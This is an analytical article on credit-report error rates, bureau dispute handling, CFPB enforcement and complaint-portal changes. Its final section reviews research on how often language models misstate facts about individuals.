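The figure of about 2 percent is a share of credit reports. The FTC counted 65 of 2,968 reports, or 2.2 percent, and 52 of 1,001 people, or 5.2 percent. CDIA's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (2013) correctly gives the figure as 2.2 percent of all credit reports, and the trade association had already told the television program *60 Minutes* that 98 percent of reports were ["materially accurate"](#). Some later accounts apply the figure to people. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy of U.S. Consumer* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) gives it as 2.2 percent of participants in the abstract and of credit files in the body.

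The two rates differ because an error often appears at only one bureau. Suppose only one of the three bureaus has the son's late payment in Daniel Smith Sr.'s file. Smith then counts as a person with an error, but only one of his three reports is wrong. The 65 reports with costly errors belonged to 52 people, so at least 39 of those people had a costly error at only one bureau.

The more useful rate depends on what the lender does. If a car dealer orders a single report on a randomly chosen customer, the chance that it contains such an error is about 2 percent. But a person who applies to several lenders over the years will probably have reports pulled from all three bureaus, so 5 percent is closer to that person's risk. A lender that averages three scores reduces the effect of an error in any one report. Turner and colleagues note that 4.1 percent of the FTC's participants had at least one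 report whose score changed by 30 points or more, but only 1.6 percent had an average change that large across their reports.

The error rate per person also rises with the number of sources. If ten lenders each have a wrong record for 1 percent of their customers, a bureau that combines all ten will have an error in nearly 10 percent of its files, even though no lender has become more careless. This is a good reason to check how much data the files contain before comparing error rates per person over time.

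### Did a changed entry mean an error?

Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee that the FTC's study treated errors as confirmed if the bureau had changed the report. Every "confirmed" error in the study's table is therefore an inference, because nobody on the research team examined the bank's books or decided who was right. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that it had observed only changes, and that some furnishers may change an entry automatically or because they can't confirm the original.

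A dispute's outcome doesn't always show whether the entry was accurate. A true entry may be removed because the furnisher didn't answer in time, and Turner and colleagues report that some furnishers change data by default whenever somebody disputes it, whatever their records show. A false entry may remain because the check was superficial. It may also remain in a mixed file, which contains another person's data, because the bank correctly confirms that person's account.

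Jennifer Cushman's case shows that a credit bureau's decision to change an entry can be a poor guide to whether the entry was wrong. An impostor had applied for three cards in her name, and TransUnion at first deleted only the one whose issuer its clerk could not reach. Under the FTC's method, that entry would have counted as a confirmed error and the other two would not, though all three were fraudulent.

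A smaller problem was that the research team never received confirmation that 23 of the 262 people had mailed their dispute letters. Ten of them presumably had, because their new reports contained changes. The other 13 count as people whose disputes failed, though some may never have filed one.

The FTC used several definitions of a confirmed error to show how much the error rate depends on the definition. If the bureau must have changed every disputed entry, 9.7 percent of participants had a confirmed error. If any change is enough, 20.6 percent did, and if every allegation is counted as true, 26.2 percent did. After the actual disputes, the FICO scores for 62 reports, about 2 percent of the total, rose by more than 25 points. Based on the provisional scores, 150 reports, or about 5 percent, would have gained that much if the bureaus had accepted every allegation.

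The true error rate could in principle fall outside the range between these two figures. Even the strict definition counts entries that a furnisher deleted without checking, so the true rate of errors of the kind participants alleged could be below 9.7 percent. The 26.2 percent figure leaves out any errors that participants failed to notice.

In 2015 the FTC followed up with the 165 people whose disputes had left at least one entry unchanged, and 121 took part. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still believed that some of it was wrong. Only 38 of the 84 planned to continue their dispute; 42 planned to give up and four were undecided.

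The survey measviews only what people believed about their reports. Still, nearly a third of the group conceded that the disputed information was correct, so assuming that every allegation was true overstates how often the people who disputed were right. The 84 who did not concede may include many with false entries, or many who misremember an old bill, and the survey cannot separate them. It shows that people who drop a dispute have often not changed their minds, so it would be wrong to treat silence after a rejection as agreement.

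The FTC also checked whether deleted negative entries had come back. It found two cases, about 1 percent of the people whose reports had changed. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, but the FTC would probably have found more if deleted entries commonly came back.

A better test would use entries that researchers already know to be true or false. Turner and colleagues suggest two checks that the FTC did not do: adding false entries to credit reports to see whether people spot them, and auditing disputes in depth to find out whether the borrower or the furnisher was right.

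### The audit the industry paid for

A year before the FTC's report, the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a consulting group, published an audit with a similar design. The three largest bureaus commissioned it, according to American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says*. Turner and his colleagues work at PERC, so in comparing the two studies they were comparing their own organization's work with the FTC's.

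A market research firm, Synovate, contacted 57,466 members of its consumer panel and recruited 2,338, a response rate of 4.1 percent. It chose them to match the census on age, income, race, marital status and gender, but it couldn't select by credit score. The participants reviewed 3,876 reports. Most reviewed only one report each, because the bureaus send each other corrections, and a correction at one bureau could have hidden the effect of a dispute at another. Participants had a guidebook but no research associate to help them, and had to file their own disputes.

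These are the shares of reports whose scores improved after a dispute. The last column is PERC's estimate of what would have happened if everyone who found a potential error had disputed it:

| Change in the report | FTC | PERC | PERC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase in score | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Increase of 25 points or more | about 2% | just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Better credit tier | 2.2% | just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

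PERC's participants suspected an error in 19.2 percent of reports but disputed only 12.7 percent. In the FTC's audit, the associates wrote the dispute letters, and nearly everyone who found a material error disputed it. Turner and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the gap between the results, and the adjusted figures for score increases are very close to the FTC's.

The adjustment is probably too generous, because PERC assumed that people who did not dispute would have succeeded as often as those who did. Eighty-six percent of the accounts that PERC's participants disputed changed in some way, whereas the bureaus changed only 56 percent of the account errors alleged in the FTC's audit. The two counts are not exactly alike, but one plausible explanation for the gap is that people who have to write their own letters mainly dispute the clear cases. If so, the weaker cases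 they left undisputed would have added fewer corrections than PERC assumed.

The tier results also still differ after the adjustment. PERC used VantageScore, a competitor of FICO's score, and drew its tiers differently, so the difference in this row may reflect the tiers as much as the errors. Overall, though, the industry's audit is consistent with the FTC's. Both found suspected errors in roughly a fifth of reports and large score effects in a few percent at most. Much of the public disagreement came from comparing PERC's percentages of reports with the FTC's percentages of people. American Banker also confused the two when it wrote that 0.93 percent *of the consumers* had gained at least 25 points, a figure that PERC had calculated from reports.

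### What volunteers find

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit best known for testing products, has published much higher rates. In 2021 it asked volunteers to check their own credit reports and answer a survey, and 34 percent of nearly 6,000 said they had found at least one error. Most of those errors were in personal details such as names and addresses, and only 11 percent of the volunteers reported an error in account information. In 2024 it repeated the survey with WorkMoney, an advocacy group. Of several thousand volunteers, 44 percent found an error, and 27 percent found one that Consumer Reports classed as serious.

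Neither project tested the allegations through disputes or recalculated scores, so the results are most comparable to the FTC's "one in four", though only loosely, because the FTC left out errors in personal details. *Witness Statement of Syed Ejaz* (2021), testimony to Congress by a Consumer Reports analyst, also cites the FTC's rates of 21 and 5 percent. CDIA replied for the industry in *Consumer Reports story includes false misleading information on credit report errors* (2021), warning against drawing too many conclusions from "non-empirical surveys of consumers". The warning is reasonable, although a count of what thousands of people found is empirical.

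People who already suspect a problem have more reason to volunteer. If one person in ten has an error, and those people are twice as likely to sign up as everyone else, 18 percent of the volunteers will have one. A survey that people return after checking their reports can also overstate the error rate because, as Turner and colleagues observe, someone who found nothing may not bother to send it back. The increase from 34 to 44 percent could therefore reflect a change in who took part, so it is not good evidence that credit reports got worse.

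The FTC and PERC reduced the second problem by recruiting people before the review and asking all of them what they had found. They could not remove the first problem because they needed each person's permission to review their credit report, and about 96 percent of the people they approached did not take part.

The FTC had data on the people who ignored its letters. After weighting this group to match the participants' credit scores, it found the two groups similar in late payments, debts in collection and most other respects. But participants had larger installment loans, slightly more credit cards and more than twice as many accounts under dispute (0.15 per person, compared with 0.065). The FTC reasoned that people who had already disputed entries might have fewer errors left to find. It seems at least as likely that they joined because they were having trouble with their reports.

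Other differences may have lowered the rate. Compared with the census, the sample had too few people over 60 and far too few people without a college education. Both groups had more confirmed errors than the groups that were overrepresented, the young and the highly educated. The FTC expected the overall bias to be modest, which is a fair guess, but it can't prove this from its data.

### Errors the audits did not count

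An audit that relies on people to report mistakes will miss most of those in their favor. Participants mainly disputed negative entries, and the FTC said it could not estimate how often a report makes someone look like a better risk than they are, for example because a lender never reported a default. For a lender, a missing default is as much an error as a false one, so these studies measure harm to borrowers rather than the overall accuracy of the files.

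These audits also provide little information about the reports lenders receive. A bureau may have a correct file on the borrower but send the wrong one because the lender supplied only some of the borrower's details. The FTC did not design its audit to catch this. An older study suggests that the problem matters. In 2002, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Credit Reporting Association examined 1,500 files requested by mortgage lenders and found that about one in ten came with an extra report. Some of these extra reports belonged to the wrong person or mixed several people's data, while others resulted from variations in the borrower's name.

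Mistakes in names and addresses make up little of the FTC's results because they do not affect FICO scores. Participants alleged 154 of them, and bureaus changed 64 percent, a higher rate than for accounts or debts in collection. The true number was larger, because the team did not order new reports for people who had found no other errors. Such mistakes can later lead to a mixed file, which combines different people's records.

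The sample also excluded people with too little credit history to have a score, and the study did not cover the reports that screening companies sell to landlords and employers.

There has been no comparable federal audit since. The FTC's 2020 report to Congress, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes*, still relied on the 2012 study for its discussion of accuracy. Since that study, the bureaus have removed some debts in collection, which were the second most common subject of dispute in it, and this may have lowered the error rate. New kinds of loans in the files may have raised it.

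## What dispute and complaint records show

A research associate wrote the dispute letters for the people in the FTC's audit, but most people have no such help. In 2011, the three largest bureaus received about 8 million disputes covering 32 to 38 million entries, according to the CFPB (2012). Someone who wrote to all three bureaus is counted three times in the 8 million. The bureaus don't publish the outcomes of these disputes. Most of what outsiders know comes from regulators who have examined the process and from people who complained to the CFPB.

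### From a letter to a code

Suppose Daniel Smith Sr. writes to a bureau that the late payment in his file belongs to his son, and encloses his own bank statements. As of 2012, a bureau employee would read the letter and choose one or two codes from a list of 29, such as one for an account that isn't his. If Smith disputed the entry online, he would choose the code himself. The bureau could include up to 255 characters of explanation, but in 2011 the bureaus included any text in only 26 percent of the disputes they forwarded.

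The bureau then checked whether its own rules let it settle the dispute without the furnisher. It might accept Smith's correction of a misspelled address, or reject a dispute identical to one it had already closed. The bureaus settled or rejected an average of 15 percent of disputes this way. The CFPB didn't know how many of those went in the consumer's favor.

The rest went to the furnishers through e-OSCAR, an electronic network owned by Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and a smaller bureau, Innovis. An employee at the bank typically looked up the account in the bank's electronic records and selected one of four answers: the entry is accurate, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud. The bureau generally followed that answer.

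The law requires bureaus to forward all relevant information, but in 2012 e-OSCAR could not carry attachments, so Smith's bank statements would probably have stayed at the bureau. Industry sources cited technical limits, privacy and the difficulty of telling whether a consumer's document is genuine. The bureaus also argued that the codes summarize most disputes fairly and completely. That may be true of a wrong balance, which the bank can look up, but it is much less true of a mixed file like Smith's, in which the bank's own record is correct. In late 2011, a third of the disputes in e-OSCAR came from people who said an account was not theirs, because of a mistake or identity theft.

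The CFPB collected these figures on how disputes ended, most of them originally from CDIA, the bureaus' trade association:

| Result | 2002 | 2004 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher confirmed the entry | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Furnisher changed it | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher had it deleted | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Furnisher had it deleted because of fraud | not listed | not listed | 0.5% |
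| Bureau acted because the furnisher did not answer | 16% | 6% | 4% |

The share of confirmed entries fell by half, but this isn't necessarily good news for consumers because, as in the FTC's audit, a change doesn't prove an error. Many large furnishers automatically send the latest balance when a dispute arrives, so Smith's dispute could count as a change even if the late payment stayed in place. The last row shows that furnishers became better at answering on time, so fewer people won by default.

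### What the CFPB found at Equifax

In January 2025, the CFPB settled a case over Equifax's handling of disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings in the *Consent Order* (2025). They are therefore the CFPB's account, though it had reviewed the company's procedures and systems.

Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. By then it attached people's documents when it sent a dispute to a furnisher, but the rest of the process had changed less. People who disputed an entry online had to pick from ready-made descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes. For disputes by letter or phone, the company's procedures steered employees toward a few generic codes, and the explanations employees added were sometimes "cryptic or garbled". The furnisher replied with a two-digit code and had no way to explain what it had checked. In the vast majority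 of disputes, Equifax adopted that reply without any review, even when it held documents that contradicted the furnisher.

Equifax disregarded many of the documents people submitted with their disputes. It generally required a document to contain the person's name, address and full account number, so it could reject a lender's letter that gave only part of the number. It did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected a document. Its employees also violated company policy by not reviewing most of the documents people uploaded online.

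Equifax also presumed that a dispute was frivolous if the person had already disputed the same entry twice within 90 days and offered nothing new. This rule is sensible when the earlier reinvestigation was sound, but Equifax had no effective way to tell whether it or the furnisher had mishandled the earlier dispute, or whether an entry it had once corrected had become wrong again. In bankruptcy disputes, its policies did not direct employees to check the federal courts' inexpensive online records, even when a person's documents contradicted its data vendor's answer.

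Judging by staffing figures, people probably do not examine most disputes. The news organization ProPublica reported that TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021. That comes to nearly 900 entries per worker per working day, about eleven times the target for the clerks in Jennifer Cushman's case. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many.

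### Where the enforcement cases stand

Russell Vought became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025 and soon ordered a stop to nearly all of its work. Under him, the agency has frozen investigations, dropped cases and tried to dismiss most of its staff, although a lawsuit has blocked some of this. Its cases against the three bureaus have ended up in very different places:

| Company | Subject | Status |
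|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Handling of disputes (order of January 2025, $15 million penalty) | No termination listed; about a year to make many of the changes, then five years of compliance |
| Experian | Handling of disputes and reinsertion (lawsuit of January 2025) | Pending; the parties were gathering evidence after a ruling in January 2026 |
| TransUnion | Handling of disputes (action approved within the CFPB in July 2024) | Never filed; settlement talks ended in early 2025 |
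| TransUnion | Alleged deceptive practices (lawsuit of 2022) | Dropped in February 2025 |
| TransUnion | Delays in placing and lifting credit freezes | Order ended in November 2025 |

The latest entries in the docket for *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* are the order and the company's consent to it. When the CFPB ended the TransUnion order, it said the company had met its obligations, and it waived any alleged non-compliance.

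The complaint against Experian resembles the Equifax findings. In *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB alleges that the company routinely forwards a dispute to the furnisher and adopts its answer, despite evidence that the furnisher is unreliable. It also alleges that a deleted debt can be reinserted when a new furnisher reports it, because Experian's matching may not recognize the debt. This could easily happen when a lender sells a debt to a collector. Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

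### What a complaint record contains

A person who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The agency forwards the complaint to the company and does not normally decide who is right. The company has up to 60 days to give a final response, and it chooses the label for the outcome: monetary relief, non-monetary relief, explanation without relief, or administrative response. An administrative response sends the complaint back, for example because the company thinks an unauthorized third party wrote it. Relief therefore means that the company says it changed something or paid the person who complained. For credit bureaus, it nearly always means a change to a credit report.

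Consumers file far more disputes than complaints. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, or about 9 million a year, whereas the CFPB received about 5.1 million complaints about all three bureaus in 2025. In 88 percent of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered that year, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. Complaint records mostly leave out people whose disputes went well, so the relief rate for complaints cannot be used as the success rate for disputes.

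The best-known relief figures are for "covered" complaints, an even narrower group. These complaints are about incorrect information or a poor investigation, and come from people who say they already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the three bureaus to review these complaints and report the results to the CFPB. The bureaus reported relief in nearly 25 percent of them in 2019 and in less than 2 percent in 2021.

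The CFPB reported in January 2022 that the bureaus had changed how they responded to complaints. Equifax usually promised to investigate and then failed to report the result. TransUnion often did the same or refused to act because it suspected a third party had sent the complaint, and Experian frequently refused for that reason. More than half of the covered complaints did not get the review the law requires. Part of the fall in reported relief may therefore reflect unreported corrections, because any that Equifax made later through its dispute process would not have counted. But the complaints that bureaus refused to consider led to no corrections through the complaint process.

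The bureaus changed how they responded to complaints after that criticism. According to the CFPB's next *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023), TransUnion reported relief in most covered complaints in 2022, Experian in nearly half, and Equifax in almost none. To find out why, the agency examined complaints from July 2022 that people had sent to all three bureaus on the same day, with the same text and attachments. Equifax labeled 53 of its 8,693 responses as relief, but 4,415 of the 8,693, or 51 percent, contained words such as "update" or "delete" that suggested a change. TransUnion reported relief in 45 percent of the same set and Experian in 29 percent.

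So the bureau with the lowest reported rate may well have made the most changes. The word search is inexact because it also picked up phrases such as "not on file", which can mean there was nothing to correct. But the gap between 53 and 4,415 is still a good reason to distrust any comparison that relies only on the companies' labels.

### Does enforcement drive correction?

According to ProPublica's March 2026 analysis of CFPB complaint data, Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and by October the company was granting relief about half as often as before. Equifax, which had just signed its settlement, mostly kept up with the growing number of complaints.

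Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost roughly 85 points from her credit score when her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan appeared on her credit reports. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus, including Equifax despite its better relief rate, replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In December she sent another dispute with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

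ProPublica links the decline to the weakening of the CFPB, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. All three bureaus receive complaints through the same form, often from the same people, so a general rise in weak complaints should have lowered all three rates. But the only bureau that avoided a steep drop was under a binding order. The rise in relief after the CFPB's criticism in 2022 also fits this explanation.

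Experian's situation complicates that explanation, because it was defending a CFPB lawsuit over disputes for almost all of 2025. The agency asked to pause the case, but a judge refused in March, Law360 reported. If the threat of a penalty were enough, Experian would have had more reason than TransUnion to keep granting relief. Perhaps the lawsuit was not much of a threat because the agency had tried to pause it, or perhaps an order with continuing oversight works better than a lawsuit over past conduct. Three companies are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

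Experian's decline also seems to have started earlier. It reported relief in nearly half of covered complaints in 2022 but in only about 20 percent of complaints in 2024, when the CFPB was still an active regulator. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of complaints, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Relief rates also depend on how companies label their responses. Equifax's rate depends on when it began to record its changes as relief, and its settlement does not specifically mention CFPB complaints. The CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now sends those without enough documentation to an internal channel. Some of those complaints may have led to corrections that do not appear in the public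 data. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about its decline.

The total number of corrections rose. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Since Experian contributed very little, Equifax and TransUnion must account for nearly all of the 2025 figure.

The record supports the claim that regulatory pressure changes how bureaus respond to complaints. It is weaker evidence that pressure changes how many false entries they correct, because bureaus can correct an entry without applying the label, and the label doesn't show whether the entry was false. A better test would repeat the CFPB's comparison of identical complaints for 2024 and 2025, and read the responses instead of counting the labels.

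### Credit repair firms, templates and AI tools

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and mainly blame credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Experian argued in a public comment letter that the vast majority of recent complaints were of this kind and that it should not have to answer individual complaints forwarded by the CFPB.

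The increase in complaints is certainly too large for errors alone to explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals for complaints about all financial products:

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88 percent, were about credit or consumer reporting. The number of people who complained is smaller, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session and can come back later. People in Georgia filed 462,641 of these complaints and people in Washington State filed 41,053, although Georgia has only about 40 percent more residents. More people in Georgia may have damaged credit, and so more to dispute, but an elevenfold difference suggests that local habits or businesses also matter.

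The CFPB's current leadership largely agrees with the bureaus. It wrote that language models and AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks such as filing a form) "empower bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". It also cited social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain. The agency did not estimate how many complaints AI tools had written. These tools can't account for the whole increase, because complaints had nearly tripled by 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Complaints written with a chatbot can also describe real errors.

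Illegitimate complaints are hard to recognize from their wording. A study that the bureaus commissioned found shared language in nearly half of complaints and treated it as a sign that credit repair firms were involved. But people also copy sample letters, and in 2020 and 2021 the bureaus screened out complaints that used wording the CFPB and FTC recommended. Third parties are also allowed to complain on someone's behalf if they have permission and disclose their role.

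The CFPB tested whether the bureaus' screens had removed the right complaints. If a strict screen filters out baseless complaints, those that pass should succeed more often than complaints in a period without it. The agency compared complaints that got an individual response before and after the bureaus relaxed their screens in 2022, and used only responses from employees who had worked in both periods. The bureaus had granted relief in 14 percent of complaints under the strict screens and granted it in more than 56 percent afterward. (The raw rates, under 3 and over 48 percent, would have been misleading, because a complaint that was screened out had no chance of relief.)

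This is strong evidence that the screens caught many valid complaints, though it probably exaggerates their effect. The bureaus were under criticism and were taking longer over each complaint, so the same employees may have become more willing to make changes. The bureaus also announced in 2022 that they would change how they report medical debts, which may have led to more deletions.

More recent data raise a similar doubt. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, and one nationwide bureau, which the CFPB did not name, returned more than 90 percent of them. People often complain about all three bureaus at once, so this share more likely reflects that bureau's criteria than a wave of fraud aimed at it. Experian is the most likely candidate, because the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) noted that Experian's use of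 administrative responses had increased while its relief had decreased. Complaints returned for suspected fraud do not appear in the public database. If ProPublica used that database, Experian's rate fell below 1 percent even among the complaints it had not rejected as fraudulent.

### The new complaint portal

On January 27, 2026, CDIA and the three bureaus asked the CFPB to make its complaint system harder to abuse. They wanted a notice telling people to contact the bureau first, a login that requires a phone number, and limits on how many complaints can come from one phone number or internet address. They also wanted a bureau to be able to remove a complaint from the totals if it believed the person had not contacted it first.

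New notices appeared on the complaint portal on February 4. Anyone complaining about inaccurate information must now attest that they disputed it with the bureau more than 45 days ago or that the dispute is no longer pending. Otherwise, the portal displays the message "DO NOT SUBMIT YOUR COMPLAINT HERE AT THIS TIME." In June, the CFPB announced that people who create an online account must verify both an email address and a mobile phone number. It is also considering a new category that would let bureaus return complaints from people who have not first disputed the entry.

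The timing suggests industry influence, but it doesn't prove that the letter caused the changes. The agency had already asked for public comments on its complaint form in November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. CDIA points out that the portal briefly had a similar notice around 2012. Lenders welcomed the change. A lawyer for their trade group told National Mortgage News that the aim was to reduce complaints that don't belong in the portal.

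In a letter to Vought published by Senator Kim's office (2026), Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren objected that no law requires people to dispute an entry before they complain to the CFPB. They seem to be right about this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes an earlier dispute a condition of the bureaus' duty to review a complaint, but the separate law that requires the CFPB to collect complaints contains no such condition, as the National Consumer Law Center had argued. The CFPB replies that some people and credit repair firms use complaints to get around the statutory dispute process. That may justify advising people to dispute first, but not telling them they are "required by law" to do so.

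The senators also asked how people without a mobile phone would file complaints, and whether counselors and legal aid lawyers would have to use their own phone numbers for clients. The CFPB says it is preparing guidance for authorized representatives. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center said that the notices appear even before complaints about mortgages or debt collection. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) warned that obstructing complaints also undermines law enforcement.

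Bureaus can't reliably tell who has disputed an entry before. About 90 percent of people who complain about each bureau say they have already tried to fix the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in around 37 percent of complaints and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian usually reported a higher share than consumers did. If bureaus could return complaints based on these records, TransUnion might reject most of them and Experian almost none, and the difference would have little to do with what people had done.

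The changes will also make the data harder to use. The CFPB's new manual standardizes the definition of relief, which should make companies easier to compare but will make later relief rates difficult to compare with those before 2026. Complaints could drop because fewer spurious ones arrive, or because the warnings deter people with real errors. If those people go back to a bureau's internal process, there will be no public record of whether it corrected their reports.

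## Measurements of how often language models misstate facts about people

Credit disputes produce millions of records, but false AI statements about people are rarely documented. Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents, as well as complaints from noyb, a European privacy group, and found only a small number of cases. They believe many more go unreported. To measure how often models make such errors, researchers therefore have to ask models about people and check the answers.

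### Scores on test questions

PersonQA is OpenAI's test of questions about people. Its o1 model, announced in December 2024, answered 47 percent correctly and 16 percent falsely, according to Anand's (2025) collection of developers' self-reported scores. The model presumably declined or left open the other 37 percent. If so, about a quarter of the answers it gave were false, which is the more useful figure for someone who has received an answer.

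Other tests count the false claims in longer answers. One of them, FActScore, splits a text into single claims and checks each one against a reference source. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows FActScore results for three GPT-5 models and two older ones. When the models could search the web, between 1.0 and 5.7 percent of their claims were false.

OpenAI has also used thousands of prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI model grading the answers. The news site Aigazine reported these results from the company's documentation for GPT-5.2:

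| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per answer is several times the rate per claim because an answer contains many claims. (The FTC's rates per report and per person differed for a similar reason.) The scores are for models that have all since been replaced by newer ones. They are also averages over whatever people ask ChatGPT about, so a model that rarely errs on recipes and tax rules could still often misstate facts about Daniel Smith.

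### One man's biography

Answers about private individuals are hard to grade because the grader seldom knows the truth. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) solved this problem by asking models about himself. Between April 2025 and February 2026, Monperrus, a software researcher at the Swedish university KTH, sent 33 models the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked every false claim in the replies.

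Thirteen of the 33 models made no mistakes. The other 20 each made at least one, and the worst made at least ten. Grok 4 made nine, including awards the subject never won and a fondness for photography. Several models got the year or the university of his doctorate wrong, and three called him a laureate of the European Research Council. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November and GPT-5.2 made none in December, but each model wrote only one biography, which is too few to show a trend.

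Monperrus is probably not representative of average people, though he considers himself so because he is not widely known. As a researcher with published papers and software, he has left far more text on the web than most people, and he has no known namesakes for the models to confuse him with. Most of the errors were harmless, but an employer who compared his CV with a chatbot's answer might conclude that he had lied about his degree.

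### Which facts about a person a model holds

Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns, without asking it for an answer. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) did this for 200 people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a strong web presence and half a weak one. The study used up to five facts about each person: occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender.

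For a birthplace, the test inserts the true town and 100 false alternatives into a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" and calculates the probability the model assigns to each version. A big city might rank first simply because many people come from there, so the test corrects for the probability of the same town when the sentence is about "this person" or about someone with a similar-looking name. If the true town still ranks first, the model has linked it to the person. Staufer repeated this with eleven wordings and scored how consistently the true value ranked first.

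| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no fact held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

All the models tested held more information about well-known people than about lesser-known ones. The larger Mistral model did worse than the smaller one, perhaps because its developer had filtered the training text. These were fairly small open models, and even the lesser-known people were prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry. More importantly, the test does not count false statements. A model that lacks someone's birthplace may give a false one or decline to answer.

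For people outside such databases, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a survey. In it, 303 adults from 19 EU countries entered their names in an online tool, picked traits from a list of 50 and judged GPT-4o's guesses. On average, 45 percent of the guesses were right. GPT-4o did best on sex or gender (94 percent), sexual orientation (83 percent) and native language (78 percent).

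The 55 percent error rate doesn't establish how often GPT-4o is wrong about ordinary people. The tool asked it to complete fragments such as "residence is Ho", some of which contained the first two letters of the true answer. It also told the model to output only the missing word, which left little room to decline. But many correct guesses required no knowledge of the person. Results were 50 percent accurate for participants who thought their name revealed their background, compared with 28 percent for the others.

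Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, a longer paper on the same study, argue that the model did more than pick the most common value, because it often got blue eyes right although brown is the most common color worldwide. But the participants lived in Europe, where blue eyes are much more common, and "bl" is a strong hint. The study is better evidence that people want control over what models produce about them, since 72 percent of participants wanted to be able to erase or correct it, even though they did not regard most of the output as a privacy violation.

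### Why little-known people fare worse

Training text contains a great deal about a few people and almost nothing about everyone else. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from facts that appear only once in training text, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a one in five chance that the remaining text no longer gives that person's birthday. A new question about a birthday, drawn from the same mix of people, is almost equivalent to the removed statement, so about one question in five will concern a person whose birthday is missing from the text. If the model names a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Out of 1,000 questions, that makes about 199 errors.

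The number of birthdays that appear once in the training data is used only to estimate how many are missing from it. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it was trained on.

The exact result, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of statements that appear once and *N* is the number of statements. *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur. In the example, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves a floor of 18 percent minus *δ*. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 90 points, and the formula would not guarantee any floor.

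Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), distinguishes two results in that work. The first is that a calibrated model has to make some errors, and the second is that its error rate is roughly the share of facts missing from its training text. The second result explains why obscure people are at a disadvantage. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, while a guess about someone absent from the text is nearly always wrong, so the 18 percent is an average that may not match the error rate for any one person. It also assumes that people are asked about in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, but a landlord asks about applicants, most of whom the text never mentions.

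Kalai and colleagues point out that the floor applies specifically to models fresh from the first stage of training, which pushes *δ* toward zero. A program with a list of known answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a false birthday. To encourage such behavior, they propose that tests state a confidence threshold and deduct points for errors. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A blind guess at a birthday then loses almost nine points on average, whereas under ordinary grading it gains a little.

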